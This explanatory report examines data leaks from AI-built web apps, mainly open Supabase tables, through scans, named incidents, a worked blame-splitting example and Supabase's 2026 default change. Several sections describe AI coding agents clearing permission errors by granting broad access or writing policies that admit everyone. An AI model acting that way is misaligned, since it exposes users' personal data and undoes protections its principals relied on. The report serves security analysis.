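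A smaller study found a much higher rate: according to Cornelißen, Christopher Helm examined 670 German websites in May 2026 and found almost half of the Supabase databases open. A database can be open because it serves a public list, so the seriousness of this finding also depends on what was in the tables.

All four companies sell security products or reviews, as does Abbi Labs, which repeats UpGuard's numbers to attract customers. This gives them a reason to put the largest figure in the headline, as Symbiotic Security did. Their commercial interest casts less doubt on the narrow counts, because other people can repeat the checks. A researcher on the Crissy Field study wrote on the forum Hacker News that anyone with a moderate understanding of the web could reproduce its results.

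### From the scans to a total

Nobody has counted the exposed applications across all platforms. Adding up the counts from different scans could include the same application more than once, because a Lovable application with a Supabase database could appear in several of them. UpGuard reported the largest single count of apparent personal data, at 9,104 databases.

The true number is probably higher. UpGuard would have missed many open tables with unusual names, and Crissy Field left out the built-in database that Lovable introduced in late 2025. Both looked only at what a visitor can read before logging in. Loupia (2026) notes in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* that UpGuard used no login details, so its scan couldn't find tables that open to anyone who registers.

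A rough estimate for Lovable alone is nearly 170,000 live applications exposing sensitive data. Lovable reports more than 60 million projects. The estimate assumes that 11.32% of them are live, the share that Deng and colleagues found among AI-written web applications on GitHub, and that 2.5% of the live ones expose sensitive data. The second figure comes from Crissy Field's classifier, which flagged 3,900 of the 159,041 Lovable projects in Crissy Field's collection. Both percentages come from samples that may be very different from Lovable's customers' projects. Applications in a web archive are also more likely than the average project to have real users, and therefore real data. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

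It is also uncertain how many of UpGuard's 16,326 databases belong to applications that AI wrote. Loupia reports that UpGuard blames applications designed by AI coding agents, but UpGuard selected sites because they used Supabase. Knight repeats a figure that AI tools account for only about 60% of new Supabase databases, and the share is presumably lower among older ones. The scan shows that open tables are common on a backend that AI tools favour, but an unknown proportion of them would have been open even without AI.

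Supabase's chief information security officer, Bil Harmer, replied that the platform provides secure defaults and shares responsibility for security with developers, according to Rankiteo's *Supabase Vendor Cyber Rating & Cyber Score*. The defaults were secure for tables made in the dashboard, but not for those that agents made with SQL under the automatic grants.

### What strangers could have read

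The number of applications says little about the number of people affected. UpGuard examined a few of the open databases more closely to make sure that the data was real, and Antipov describes five of them:

- A service for creators of adult content held records on 65,467 users, with names, dates of birth, details from identity documents and payment information. It also held more than 100,000 private messages.
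- A service that receives one-time login codes held more than 100,000 text messages, among them ordinary conversations between other people.
- A car parking company held the phone numbers, number plates and visit histories of more than 100,000 customers, along with notes by its staff.
- A service for people moving to Canada held almost 5,000 client records, with 884 passwords in plain text.
- A database linked to an African country's consular service held the personal details and addresses of 25,000 people, including where some of them were staying temporarily.

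Excluding the text messages, these databases hold records on about 195,000 people, as many as about 6,500 sites the size of the tutor's would hold. Crissy Field also found large numbers of records in single databases. One forum had more than 80,000 readable profiles, and one company's database contained 280,000 emails it had sent to customers.

Even a small site can seriously harm the people whose data it exposes. The 884 clients whose passwords were stored in plain text may have used the same passwords for email or banking. For a parent whose child "panics in exams", the exposure is no less serious because only twenty-nine other families were affected. The people in the text messages may never have heard of the service that stored the messages.

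UpGuard notified owners when it had confirmed a serious exposure. Judging by its method, it can't have confirmed one for most of the 16,326, so many owners may still not know.

### Where the fault lay in five named incidents

External scans count exposed applications. In a few cases, researchers also found the causes of the exposure, which included problems in the database, the generated code and the platform itself.

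| Incident | Where the fault lay | Part played by AI | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, early 2026 | Tables without row-level security | AI wrote the application | No report of any |
| Education application on Lovable, February 2026 | A reversed access check and missing row-level security | AI wrote the application | No report of any |
| Base44, July 2025 | The platform's registration system | The platform hosts AI-built applications | Base44's owner found none |
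| Adalo, July 2026 | The platform's database interface | None needed | No report of any |
| Tea, July 2025 | Open file storage | No evidence of any | Strangers copied and posted the images |

**Moltbook** is a social network where AI agents post and chat with each other. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a Supabase database that let anyone read and change all of the platform's data, including 1.5 million tokens (codes that let a program act as a particular account), 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages. The fault was that the tables had no row-level security, and Moltbook's team fixed it by switching that on within hours of hearing from Wiz. Supabase's automatic grants and whatever created the tables therefore probably both contributed. The Supabase key in the site's browser code is public and belongs there, though Rankiteo treats it as part of the fault.

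About 17,000 people controlled all the agents, so the incident affected far fewer people than the 1.5 million tokens suggest. For some of them, it reached beyond Moltbook. A few of the 4,060 private messages contained keys to OpenAI's services in plain text, and closing the database didn't cancel those keys.

**The education application** let teachers write exam questions and manage grades. Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, found 16 flaws in it and rated six of them critical, according to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*. Row-level security was missing here too, but a closed default would not have fixed the most striking flaw, which was reversed logic in a function meant to check who was making a request. The function blocked legitimate users and let in people who had not logged in. They could read users' data, delete accounts and change grades.

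The exposed data covered more than 18,000 users, including 14,928 different email addresses and full personal details for 870 people. Some of the accounts belonged to schoolchildren, and others to students and staff at universities such as UC Berkeley. Lovable had featured the application on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views.

Khan said that Lovable had closed an earlier report without acting on it. Igor Andriushchenko, Lovable's chief information security officer, replied that the company received a "proper disclosure" only on 26 February and acted within minutes. He added that Lovable did not host the database and that users are responsible for following the recommendations of the scan that runs before publication. If the scan had listed these flaws, the builder would be partly at fault. A scan can easily detect a missing policy, but detecting a reversed check is harder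 because it requires information about who should have access.

In July 2025, Wiz discovered a flaw in **Base44**'s registration system that let an attacker create a verified account on an application using only its public ID, even when the owner had limited access to colleagues. Because the flaw was in the platform, builders could not have prevented it by configuring their applications correctly. AnIntent's *Vibe-Coded Apps Are Leaking Corporate and Medical Data Across the Open Web* reports that the company patched the flaw within 24 hours. Wix, which owns Base44, said it had found no sign of abuse.

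**Adalo** had a similar problem on a much larger scale. People use this no-code platform to assemble applications from ready-made parts, so its customers resemble the tutor even when no AI is involved. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described the problem in *Adalo Database API Enables Cross-App User Data Extraction* (2026). Any logged-in user could retrieve the full user records of any application on the platform, however its owner had configured it. The flaw affected more than a million applications, and CERT/CC warned that developers could neither prevent nor repair the exposure.

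That is many times more applications than all the scans combined have found. But Adalo could fix the fault for everyone by changing one system, whereas the owners of the 16,326 databases UpGuard found each have to close their own tables.

**Tea** is an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated. In July 2025, users of the message board 4chan found an open Firebase storage area containing images from the app, then downloaded and shared them. Tea said there were about 72,000 images, including 13,000 selfies and identity documents that women had submitted to verify their identity. The news site 404 Media then reported a second exposure, of more than a million private messages.

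AI app builders of the kind the tutor uses are very unlikely to have played any part in the Tea breach, though many commentators blamed vibe coding. Tea said the images came from an old storage system and belonged to users who had registered before February 2024, a year before Karpathy coined the term. A programmer may have had help from an AI assistant, but nobody has produced evidence of that.

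Tea is also the only one of the five in which strangers are known to have taken the data and harmed people with it.

### Why there is so little evidence of theft

The lack of known thefts from AI-built applications is only mildly reassuring, because a stranger can read the tutor's bookings without leaving a trace on her page. If she had a complete log of requests, she might notice one for the whole table, since her page fetches only lesson times. But she would have to know that the log existed and what a normal request looks like.

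A thief also has little reason to announce a theft. Someone who steals phone numbers for a scam benefits if the application's owner never finds out, and the scam's victims have no way to trace it back to a booking page. In many of the thefts that become public, the thief wanted attention, as on 4chan, or demanded money.

Researchers have shown that reading this data takes little skill, but not how often anyone hostile has done it. Handelsblatt reported that, according to Cornelißen, data thieves could have been exploiting the weakness in Lovable applications for at least a year, but this does not establish that any did. Researchers could get better evidence by publishing applications with open tables of invented people, each with a working email address that appears nowhere else, and recording how soon strangers read the tables and whether anyone writes to the addresses.

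Wiz read Moltbook's data and UpGuard read parts of several databases without authorisation, so both cases strictly meet the definition of a breach even if nobody else looked. Wiz says it deleted the data it accessed. In most of these cases, nobody can tell the people whose data was exposed whether someone less careful read it first, which is what matters to them.

### What general breach statistics can add

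Annual statistics on data breaches don't settle whether theft from AI-built applications is common, partly because they count different things. *The biggest data leaker is probably not who you think it is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) ranks misconfigured databases as the leading threat to data security. But in the 2025 edition of Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report*, the best-known annual study, attackers most often got in by using stolen login details or exploiting software flaws.

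Much of that disagreement comes from the difference between an exposure and a breach. Verizon counts a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person, so it may never count an open database that a researcher finds and its owner closes. Misconfiguration can therefore be the main cause of exposure and still account for a small share of confirmed breaches.

Neither kind of statistic identifies software that AI wrote. Verizon's classification records who acted, what they did, which systems they affected and what happened to the data. It would record an open Supabase table as an error affecting a database, whether a professional or the tutor's agent had created it. The victim may not know whether AI wrote the software, particularly if a contractor built the application. A person with an ordinary web address, no logs and no security staff is also unlikely to report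 an incident.

Incident records can also misstate how many exposures there were and what caused them. Rankiteo, which rates companies for insurers, lists UpGuard's whole scan as one breach at Supabase and took 82 points off Supabase's score for it. An insurer reading that entry would see one failure by one company, but the scan involved more than 16,000 databases, each with an owner who might have set it up differently. Rankiteo also credits UpGuard with discovering the education application, which Khan had reported seven months earlier.

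Open defaults on easy-to-use platforms leaked data before AI wrote the code. The Cloud Security Alliance recalls that in 2021 UpGuard found public data feeds exposing information on a Microsoft platform for building websites with little code. UpGuard put the total at 38 million records, from government agencies, large companies and smaller organisations. Nobody knows what share of comparable sites built by people would fail the same tests today. UpGuard's 300,000 domains could help answer that, because some generated pages carry a tag naming the tool that made them. A researcher could separate those pages from the rest and compare how often each group fails the tests on the same backend.

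## Dividing the harm between platform defaults and model output

No percentage can divide the leaks between platforms and models, because many leaks require both an insecure default and a model that doesn't correct it. If the tutor's bookings leak because the backend grants access automatically and her agent adds no rule to restrict it, fixing either would prevent the leak, so each could be blamed for 100% of it.

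### A worked example

The same thing happens when a change prevents only some of the leaks. The invented figures below show the share of sites that leak under each combination.

| | Careless model | Careful model |
|---|---|---|
| Open default | 10% | 1.5% |
| Closed default | 2% | 0.5% |

Some sites leak data even though the platform blocks access by default, because a careless model responds to an error message by making the database table public. Even a careful model occasionally omits an access rule.

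Exposure is 10% under the worst combination. Closing the default alone lowers it by 8 percentage points, to 2%. Replacing the model alone lowers it by 8.5 points, to 1.5%. Doing both lowers it by 9.5 points, to 0.5%. The default therefore seems to account for 84% of the preventable exposure and the model for 89%, which add up to far more than 100%.

The excess comes from sites that either change would protect. If no site needs both changes, those sites account for 7 of the 10 points. Only the closed default would prevent another 1 point, only the careful model would prevent another 1.5, and neither would prevent the last 0.5.

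The Shapley value, from game theory, is a standard way to make the shares add up. Each change's share is the average of what it adds across every possible order of making the changes.

| Order | Credit to the default | Credit to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Default closes first | 8 points | 1.5 points |
| Model improves first | 1 point | 8.5 points |
| Average | 4.5 points | 5.0 points |

The averages add up to the full 9.5 points. The method in effect splits the shared 7 points in half by convention, not because of anything found about the sites.

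The split also depends on what the default and the model are compared with. If the careful model made no mistakes and no site using it leaked, the split would be 4 points for the default and 6 for the model, even though nothing about the leaking sites would have changed. Adding another party changes the shares too. When a leak needs both an open default and a missing rule, each gets half. If it also needs a builder who doesn't check, each of the three gets a third.

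The separate rows are more useful than the average for deciding what to do next. Once the platform has closed its default, a careful model prevents only another 1.5 points, whatever share of the harm is attributed to it.

### What code audits leave out

Researchers have not measured all four cells for real applications. Most studies see mainly one side.

The audit by Deng and colleagues covers only flaws that AI introduced into a project's code, so it excludes a backend's automatic grant of access or a web host's visibility setting. If they had audited the tutor's site, they could have recorded the missing access rule as the model's mistake, but not the grant that made the missing rule dangerous. The configuration flaws they found, 11.4% of the total, were in the project's own files.

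This filter also affects the paper's explanation of the insecurity. The paper lists three interacting sources: the agent's limitations, a workflow without the usual reviews, and the assignment of responsibility to users who lack the skills for it. It doesn't list the backend's defaults, but a study that used this filter could hardly have found them.

### What outside scans leave out

Outside scans suggest that platform defaults account for more of the harm than model output. Lederer's *We scanned 1,764 vibe-coded apps. 453 had critical vulnerabilities* reports that 183 of 190 critical findings were open Supabase tables. The other seven included flaws in two Replit applications that let a visitor read someone else's record by changing the number in the address. One application returned bookings and the other returned health-related records.

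Open tables made up 96% of the serious problems found by scanning, but their share of all serious problems in these applications may differ because some problems are harder to scan for. A scanner can test a table with one request and the public key. To test whether one parent can read another's booking after logging in, it would need an account, and probably two. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* describes an analysis by Xint.io, which runs an AI tool that attacks applications to find their weaknesses. The most common of the 434 exploitable flaws it found included authorization errors, exposed secrets, and denial of service, which lets an attacker make a site unavailable. A company scanning strangers' sites can't safely test for denial of service, since a successful test might take the site down.

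An outside scan also can't show which open tables result from the platform's default and which from the model's output. RowShield's *Free Supabase Security Probe* can run only two of the product's nine checks without access to the database, and the company says the probe can't tell whether a policy always evaluates to true. Crissy Field's much larger scan of Lovable sites doesn't help either because, according to Cornelißen, the firm withheld the exact access control errors to avoid publishing instructions for exploiting them.

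Someone with access to the database can tell whether an open table has no row-level security or has a policy that admits everyone. *One query to audit the PostgreSQL row-level security an AI app builder* (Naryzhnykh, 2026) describes how he checks applications he takes over from people who built them with Lovable, Bolt or v0. Supabase could run a similar query across the databases it hosts and publish how many open tables there are of each kind. The number without row-level security would be a rough upper limit on the open tables for which the model wrote no access rule. The number with a policy that admits everyone would show how often someone had written a rule that undid the protection.

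### Flaws, applications and people

Even a complete list of flaws would not show whether platform defaults or model output caused most of the harm. One application can have several flaws (a scan by Symbiotic Security found 431 critical flaws on 173 sites), and the number of people affected varies greatly between applications.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 sites like the tutor's each expose thirty families because a model left out a rule, while a platform's own error exposes 100,000 people through one large application. The model's omissions would then account for 99% of the leaking applications but only about 3% of the families and people exposed.

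Real leaks can be this uneven. *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* (Willison, 2024) describes a scan that found more than 124 million unprotected records in 900 applications using Firebase. That is an average of about 138,000 per application, although one person can appear in several records. The records included 106 million email addresses and 20 million passwords.

### Comparing platforms

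In 2026 securityscanner.dev, the company whose scans Lederer's post advertises, reported critical exposures in 7.1% of applications built with Lovable, 7.3% with Bolt and 2.1% with Replit. It found none in 200 start-ups. The groups differ in too many ways for these figures to show that Replit is safer than Lovable or that people write safer software than AI does.

The groups differ partly in how many of their applications use Supabase. Nearly all the critical findings in Lederer's post were open Supabase tables, so a platform whose applications rarely use Supabase would have a low rate of critical findings even if its code were no better. The two Replit applications that returned other people's records had a different kind of fault, which a scanner is more likely to miss.

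Lovable and Bolt have almost the same rate, and both often use Supabase. The similarity could arise because the shared backend matters most or because their models make the same mistakes.

The platforms rank differently when applications are scanned for keys written into their browser code. Lederer found such keys in 17 of 251 Bolt applications (6.8%) and 18 of 67 on Vercel, a web host (26.9%), but in no Lovable application. He attributes Lovable's result to its code generator, which by default sends requests that need a key through a server. If he is right, a default set by the app builder, not the database company, prevented the exposure.

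The start-ups are a poor comparison for the same software built without AI, because they probably have programmers, more money and different backends, and some may use AI themselves. Zero out of 200 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, which is not far below Replit's 2.1%.

The company has an interest in making AI-built applications look dangerous, since its post ends by inviting readers to scan their own. The post's totals are also hard to reconcile. The title refers to 1,764 applications, 453 of them with critical vulnerabilities, but the text describes a scan of 1,003 applications and 190 critical findings. The title's figures may combine several scans.

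Unpwned's *State of Indie Web Security 2026* (2026) makes a similar comparison but interprets it more cautiously. It found that sites with and without traces of an AI app builder differed in two protections, one against forged email and one that limits which code a page may run. It states that these differences can't be attributed to AI or to platform defaults, because the scans took place on different dates with changing methods, the sites used different hosts, and most of the AI-built sites came from Lovable.

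### The same request on different backends

A better design keeps the request and the model the same and changes only the backend. Convex's *Claude Code vs Codex* comes closest to filling in the four cells. Two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, each built the same project management application on three backends, from prompts that differed only in the backend's name. The same two agents then reviewed the code for security, and the author settled their disagreements.

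In *I vibe-coded the same app on Supabase, Convex, Vennbase, and InstantDB*, Davies used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a booking site for a fitness studio on four backends. Davies specified in the prompt that customers must not see who else had booked, and that the agent was responsible for enforcing this. Davies then had Codex look for weaknesses.

| Backend | Claude Code, security grade | Codex, security grade | Sonnet 4.6, security weaknesses |
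|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | B | B | Low |
| Supabase | C | C | Medium |
| Firebase | D | D | Not tested |
| InstantDB | Not tested | Not tested | High |
| Vennbase | Not tested | Not tested | Low |

In Convex's test, the grade changed with the backend but not with the agent, so the author concluded that the backend mattered more.

In the examples Convex describes, however, the problem was incomplete access rules written by the agents, not open defaults. On Firebase, both agents wrote a rule that recognised an organisation's creator but didn't check whether that person was still a member, so a creator whom the others had removed could become an administrator again. On Supabase, one policy let people edit their own comments without checking where the comment belonged, so someone could move a comment into another organisation's task. The agents made these mistakes, but the way the backends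 express access rules made them easy to make.

That kind of cause doesn't fit neatly on either side of the division. Closing every default would not have fixed the rules, and neither did swapping one leading agent for the other, but a backend that needed simpler rules might have.

Both tests have serious limits. Convex sells one of the backends it compared, and Davies built Vennbase. Convex graded only one build in each cell, and Claude Code's Firebase build ran out of time before anyone could check that it worked. One build can easily mislead, since results disagreed in 22% of cases when Deng and colleagues ran the same task three times under identical conditions. Davies tried slightly different prompts and found the outcomes consistent. He has no stake in Convex and also rated it safer than Supabase, which makes that part of the ranking a little more believable.

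### Different models on the same project

Switching between comparable models may not change the security flaws much. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compares automation scripts that three models wrote in response to identical requests. The scripts had the same classes of flaw in the same places, and only three flaws were unique to one model. For example, every script that collected web pages could be made to fetch addresses it should not reach. These scripts are not hosted applications, so the result does not measure the effect of a backend's defaults.

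Deng and colleagues compared models of different strength and also varied the instructions. They restored projects to the point before each of 70 flaws appeared and asked an agent to do the same task again, changing one thing at a time. They recorded how often the flaw returned in 210 runs.

| What changed | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-5.6 Terra with a short, non-expert prompt) | 25.7% |
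| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Harness with added security instructions | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 11.0% |
| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Moving from the weakest model to the middle one helped, but moving to the strongest didn't. Asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate. Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled it, apparently because the agent followed them too literally.

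The company that trains the model, the app builder that writes its standing instructions, and the person who types the request all influence the code, so even the model's share of the harm has several contributors. If the app builder the tutor used could have prevented her leak with better instructions, it is responsible for part of what looks like the model's share.

The experiment can't show how much of the harm comes from the platform, because the researchers never changed the backend's defaults. They also chose flaws that AI had already introduced once, so the percentages don't measure how likely a new site is to have a flaw.

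A researcher could test all four cells by giving the tutor's request to a weaker and a stronger model, each on a Supabase project with automatic grants and on one without them. After each build, the researcher would report any visible error with "please fix", as the tutor would, and then request the whole table as a stranger. If the real rates resembled the invented ones, 200 builds per cell would clearly distinguish a 10% leak rate (about 20 leaks) from a 2% rate (about 4). Reliably distinguishing 1.5% from 0.5% would take about 1,500 builds per cell, or 6,000 in total. At the roughly $6 that Convex paid for each Supabase build, 6,000 builds would cost about $36,000, and a simple booking site should cost less.

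### Leaks that a default can cause alone

Those who put most of the blame on defaults can point to leaks that no model could have prevented. VPS.org, which rents out servers, had a one-click template for installing Supabase. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-16503* (2026), the template made the database reachable from outside the server and set the password to "postgres". Its networking also bypassed the server's standard firewall, so even an owner who had configured that firewall was exposed. Row-level security would not have restricted a stranger who logged in as the administrator, however well an agent had written the policies.

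Following a platform's instructions doesn't always prevent leaks either. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined 972,546 applications on sites where people share AI models and programs that use them. It flagged 936 that followed the official guidance for handling secrets but may still have leaked them through publicly readable logs. Manual checks confirmed many of these leaks. Adalo's customers had a similar problem on a larger scale. CERT/CC found that they had no setting that could prevent the exposure.

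Willison described the 900 leaking Firebase applications in March 2024, before the present wave of AI app builders, and attributed the leaks to development teams' mistakes with the platform's security rules. If people and models keep making the same mistake on the same kind of backend, changing the backend looks more promising than waiting for them to stop.

But a default that causes a leak entirely by itself is a special case. The 936 applications were about 0.1% of those examined. The Firebase leaks are evidence that people find the rules difficult, not that their databases were open when they started.

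### Leaks that no closed default would have stopped

The argument for holding the model responsible is that handling a platform's documented defaults is part of building an application on it. Supabase tells developers to turn on row-level security when they create a table with SQL. A competent developer using Supabase would do so, so an agent that doesn't has made a mistake, even if the same SQL would be harmless on another platform. The tutor can't correct that mistake. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) states that if the person doesn't supply the security requirement, "the generator's default is what ships".

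Many flaws would also remain whatever the backend's defaults were. The education application on Lovable had a reversed access check, and the login that Grok wrote for Claroc added strangers to the team. More than half of the flaws in the audit by Deng and colleagues were in server code, where a database's default settings often have no effect. Their repeated tasks are stronger evidence. With the project and backend unchanged, asking for production-ready code cut the rate from 25.7% to 11.0%, so the model could often write protection that it had left out.

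Even with that request, about one run in nine reproduced the flaw. For open tables, a single setting can protect everyone, so relying on the model alone means accepting failures that the platform could have prevented. No such setting exists for a reversed access check, so either the model has to write the check correctly or a reviewer has to catch the error.

### When the division itself misleads

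There are also good reasons not to divide the harm at all. A Lovable customer may get the model, its standing instructions and the connection to the backend in one company's product. To that customer, the platform and the model may be parts of a single purchase, whichever of them caused the leak. The parts also affect each other. In Convex's test, the agents' mistakes depended on the backend they were writing for.

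Each party's share in causing the harm is also a poor measure of who should have acted. The tutor's failure to check the table may have been as necessary to the leak as the missing rule, but she had the least chance of noticing the problem. Deng and colleagues describe this mismatch, in which the agent does most of the design and programming but the user remains responsible for reviewing it.

Refusing to divide the harm is also risky, because it can give every company a reason to wait for the others. Cornelißen reports that when Handelsblatt confronted Lovable with Crissy Field's findings, the company called them an industry-wide problem. That may be true, but Lovable's customers can't learn from that answer what Lovable could have prevented. In the worked example, closing the default alone removes 8 of the 10 points of exposure however anyone divides the blame, and a platform can do that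 without waiting for a better model.

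## What happened when platforms changed defaults or checked applications before publication

Supabase closed its open default in 2026, but only for new tables. In the same year, Lovable made its pre-publication security scan automatic, though it usually lets people publish regardless of what the scan finds. Older platforms had also closed their defaults but left many existing systems open.

### What older platforms closed

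Early versions of MongoDB, a database that developers install on their own servers, by default accepted connections without a password from any computer that could reach them. In 2014 the company changed its packages for the main Linux systems so that new installations accepted connections only from the same machine. Attackers still found tens of thousands of open MongoDB databases in January 2017, deleted the data and left ransom notes. Later that year, the company made the same change in the rest of its downloads.

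The new default couldn't protect databases that were already running. Their owners had installed them on servers the company didn't control, and an upgrade usually keeps the existing settings file. Elasticsearch, which companies use to search large collections of their own data, had a similar problem. Version 8 turned on passwords and encryption by default in 2022, but both stayed off by default for anyone who remained on version 7.

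In April 2023, Amazon began blocking public access by default to new storage areas in S3, its file storage service, but left existing ones alone. Amazon runs S3 on its own servers, so it could have closed those too, but that would have broken websites that deliberately serve pictures from public storage. Storage areas created by hand in Amazon's web console were already closed by default, so the change mainly affected those created by programs. Supabase similarly protected tables by default when they were created in its dashboard but not when they were created with SQL.

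The dates of these changes don't show how much exposure fell. Even a drop in the share of open databases would be weak evidence, because adding closed databases lowers the share without fixing any open ones. If 100 of a platform's 1,000 databases are open and 1,000 new ones start closed, the open share drops from 10% to 5%, but the same 100 databases are still exposed.

Firebase's test mode affects existing databases because its open rule expires, but the owner then has to write a new rule. The researchers who found 900 leaking Firebase applications contacted the owners, and Willison (2024) reports that only 24% of those contacted released a fix. Some owners may have mistaken a stranger's email for spam, so a warning from the platform might work better. Still, the figure suggests that most open databases stay open when closing them depends on the owner.

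### Supabase's changes in 2026

Supabase made two changes during the year, each in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The public key no longer gives access to a list of the database's tables | New projects |
| 8 April | The same | All existing projects |
| 28 April | The person creating a project can turn off the automatic grants | New projects |
| 30 May | The automatic grants are off by default | New projects, over a few weeks |
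| 30 October | The same | New tables in existing projects |

Before March, anyone with the public key could request a list of a database's tables, columns and data types. A stranger could use the list to work out what data to request, though the list itself contained no one's data. Supabase's *Breaking Change* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.1% of projects had used the list with the public key in the previous 24 hours. The company emailed the customers it saw using the list and ended this access for every project within two months of announcing the change.

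The automatic grants were harder to remove because pages that read the database directly depend on them. Supabase gave existing projects six months' notice and promised in its announcement that tables already in use would keep their grants. If the tutor launched her site in March with an open bookings table, that table is still open, although a payments table her agent adds in December would start closed. Abbi Labs, which advertises its own scanner on the same page, says the October step took effect on schedule.

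The company said it made the change because agents now create many tables that no person reviews. The new default applies however someone creates a table, so it removes the difference between tables created in the dashboard and those created with SQL. It also covers the administrator key, which skips row-level security but still needs a grant. An agent can therefore no longer make a new table's error disappear just by putting that key in the page.

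Supabase closed the first of the database's two checks but left the second, row-level security, optional. It now offers a setting that turns row-level security on for new tables, but a plain SQL command still creates a table without it unless someone has chosen that setting.

The change closed none of the 16,326 databases that UpGuard had reported in September, because their tables already existed. Supabase could probably have withdrawn the grants from existing tables that receive no requests from visitors' browsers, such as forgotten copies and old drafts, without breaking many sites. It can presumably identify those tables, since it had counted how many projects used the list of tables. The tutor's bookings table would have stayed open, though, because her page uses it every day.

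Owners can close an old table with one command. Supabase's Security Advisor, the automatic checker in its dashboard, lists the tables worth reviewing. The company also scheduled four emails to the owners and administrators of every active project. Those emails announced the new default, which could break an application when someone added a table. An owner with no plans to add one could reasonably have ignored the emails, and any open tables would have stayed open.

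### Whether exposure has fallen

The large scans can't show whether the new default has worked. Crissy Field's collection of Lovable projects runs from December 2025 to September 2026, so it covers the periods before and after the change on 30 May, but Cornelißen's reported totals combine them. Separating projects by the date their database was created would allow a rough comparison.

Cornelißen concludes that little had changed since Helm's study of German websites in May. This reasonably describes the overall situation but doesn't test the new default, because the two studies covered different sites and used different methods, and many of the tables in both must be older than the change.

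Closing the list of tables slows down thieves, but it also makes scans harder to compare. Researchers could once request every table's name but now have to guess, so a later scan may find fewer open tables even if just as many exist. Comparing scans from before and after 8 April would therefore overstate how many tables had closed.

The new default could still soon apply to most databases. People create more than a million databases a week, so over five million have started since 30 October, and the automatic grants are off in those unless their creators turned them back on. However, older databases have had the most time to accumulate people's data.

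### How an agent can undo the new default

The main concern about Supabase's change is that an AI agent may undo it to make a page work, because the permission error includes the command that adds the missing grant.

How much access an agent reopens depends on which command it runs. Suppose the tutor's new bookings table has no grants and has row-level security turned off.

| What the agent runs | What a stranger without an account can then do | Tables created later |
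|---|---|---|
| The suggested command, after a logged-in parent's request fails | Nothing | Closed |
| The suggested command, after a request to read the table without logging in fails | Read every booking | Closed |
| Supabase's commands for restoring the old behaviour | Read, change and delete every booking | Open |

The suggested command grants only the missing permission, and only to the role whose request failed. Running it can still expose the whole table, but strangers can't change or delete rows as they could under the old default. A read-only grant would have stopped Palmer from adding his "paid" record to Linkable's table.

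A booking page also has to add rows, so the tutor's agent would soon get a second error and grant permission to add rows too. If parents log in first, both permissions go to logged-in users, which keeps strangers out only if they can't create accounts.

Supabase published riskier commands for restoring the old behaviour, meant for people whose applications break under the new default. One restores the automatic grants for future tables, and another grants full access to every existing table in the main area of the database. Supabase tells people to then withdraw access from any table they want to keep private. An agent facing errors on six tables might run the second command to clear them all at once, and the tutor would not know which tables to close afterward.

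Agents may also routinely add grants before any error appears. Supabase's own example of a safe table has three steps: add the grants, turn on row-level security and write a policy. The first step gives read access to visitors who haven't logged in, although the policy in the third step admits only logged-in users. This is harmless if the agent completes all three steps, but if it adds the grants without turning on row-level security, anyone can read the table.

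*Supabase's May 30 Default Flip*, by FlareCanary, recommends similar grant commands for every new table, with a table of invoices as its example. If agents learn to include these grants every time, the new default will protect very little, and the data will again depend on row-level security alone.

Deng and colleagues found that agents sometimes weaken protections to clear errors. But their audit counted only the fixes that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents reopen a closed table or write the right rule. Supabase also publishes instructions for agents, which include the grants, and its *Developer Update* (2026) announced switches for exposing one table at a time. Both make a narrow fix easier, but agents can still apply a broad one.

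The closed default is most likely to help with tables that no page uses. Suppose the tutor's agent copies her bookings into a backup table before changing the original. Under the old default, strangers could read that copy if row-level security was off, but the new default blocks them. Because her page never requests the backup, no error appears and nobody has a reason to make the table public.

Supabase is in the best position to find out what agents do with tables that pages use. It could count how often someone grants access to logged-out visitors within a few minutes of a permission error, and how many of the tables opened this way have no row-level security. It could also publish how many new projects turn the automatic grants back on.

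### Applications that stopped working

FlareCanary's post explains how the change could break applications, but gives no count of applications that broke. The company is building a product that detects such failures, so it has a reason to emphasise the danger.

According to FlareCanary, Supabase's software for testing on a developer's own computer kept the automatic grants, so an application could pass its tests and fail once it was live. The same code could also work in a project created in March and fail in one created in June.

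Some pages also hide the error. Programmers often write code that shows an empty list when no data arrives, without checking why. The tutor would then see a blank calendar instead of "permission denied", just as she does when a policy is missing.

This could lead an agent to a worse result than the error would. If the tutor reports only that her bookings are missing, the agent may first suspect the policy and write one that admits everyone. The calendar stays blank because the database checks the grant before the policy. The agent then finds and adds the missing grant, and the bookings appear. Unless the agent also removes the policy it wrote, anyone with that grant can now access every booking.

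### What Lovable's scan now checks

Lovable's first security scan, which Palmer criticised in 2025, would pass a policy that gave everyone access. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* argues that such a scan gives people a false sense of security. Superblocks sells a competing product, but the argument is sound.

In June 2026 Lovable (2026) announced a faster scan that runs automatically whenever someone publishes. It takes 10 to 15 seconds, while the previous scan took several minutes. Lovable says the new scan flags both tables without row-level security and rules that give everyone access, which addresses the main criticism of the first version. It also checks for outdated packages with known vulnerabilities.

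Unlike the automatic checks, a separate set of advanced checks reads the application's code for weak access checks, unsafe handling of visitors' input and keys left in it. These would have had a better chance of finding the reversed access check in the education application. Lovable's *Security view* says the advanced checks usually take 3 to 13 minutes, and with few exceptions someone has to start or schedule them.

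Lovable recommends the advanced checks before a public launch and for applications that handle sensitive data. To follow that advice, the tutor has to realise that "dyslexic, panics in exams" is sensitive data and find the right page in the settings. The checks are free for users and can run in the background, so Lovable could start them after every first publication without making anyone wait, though it would have to pay for many more scans.

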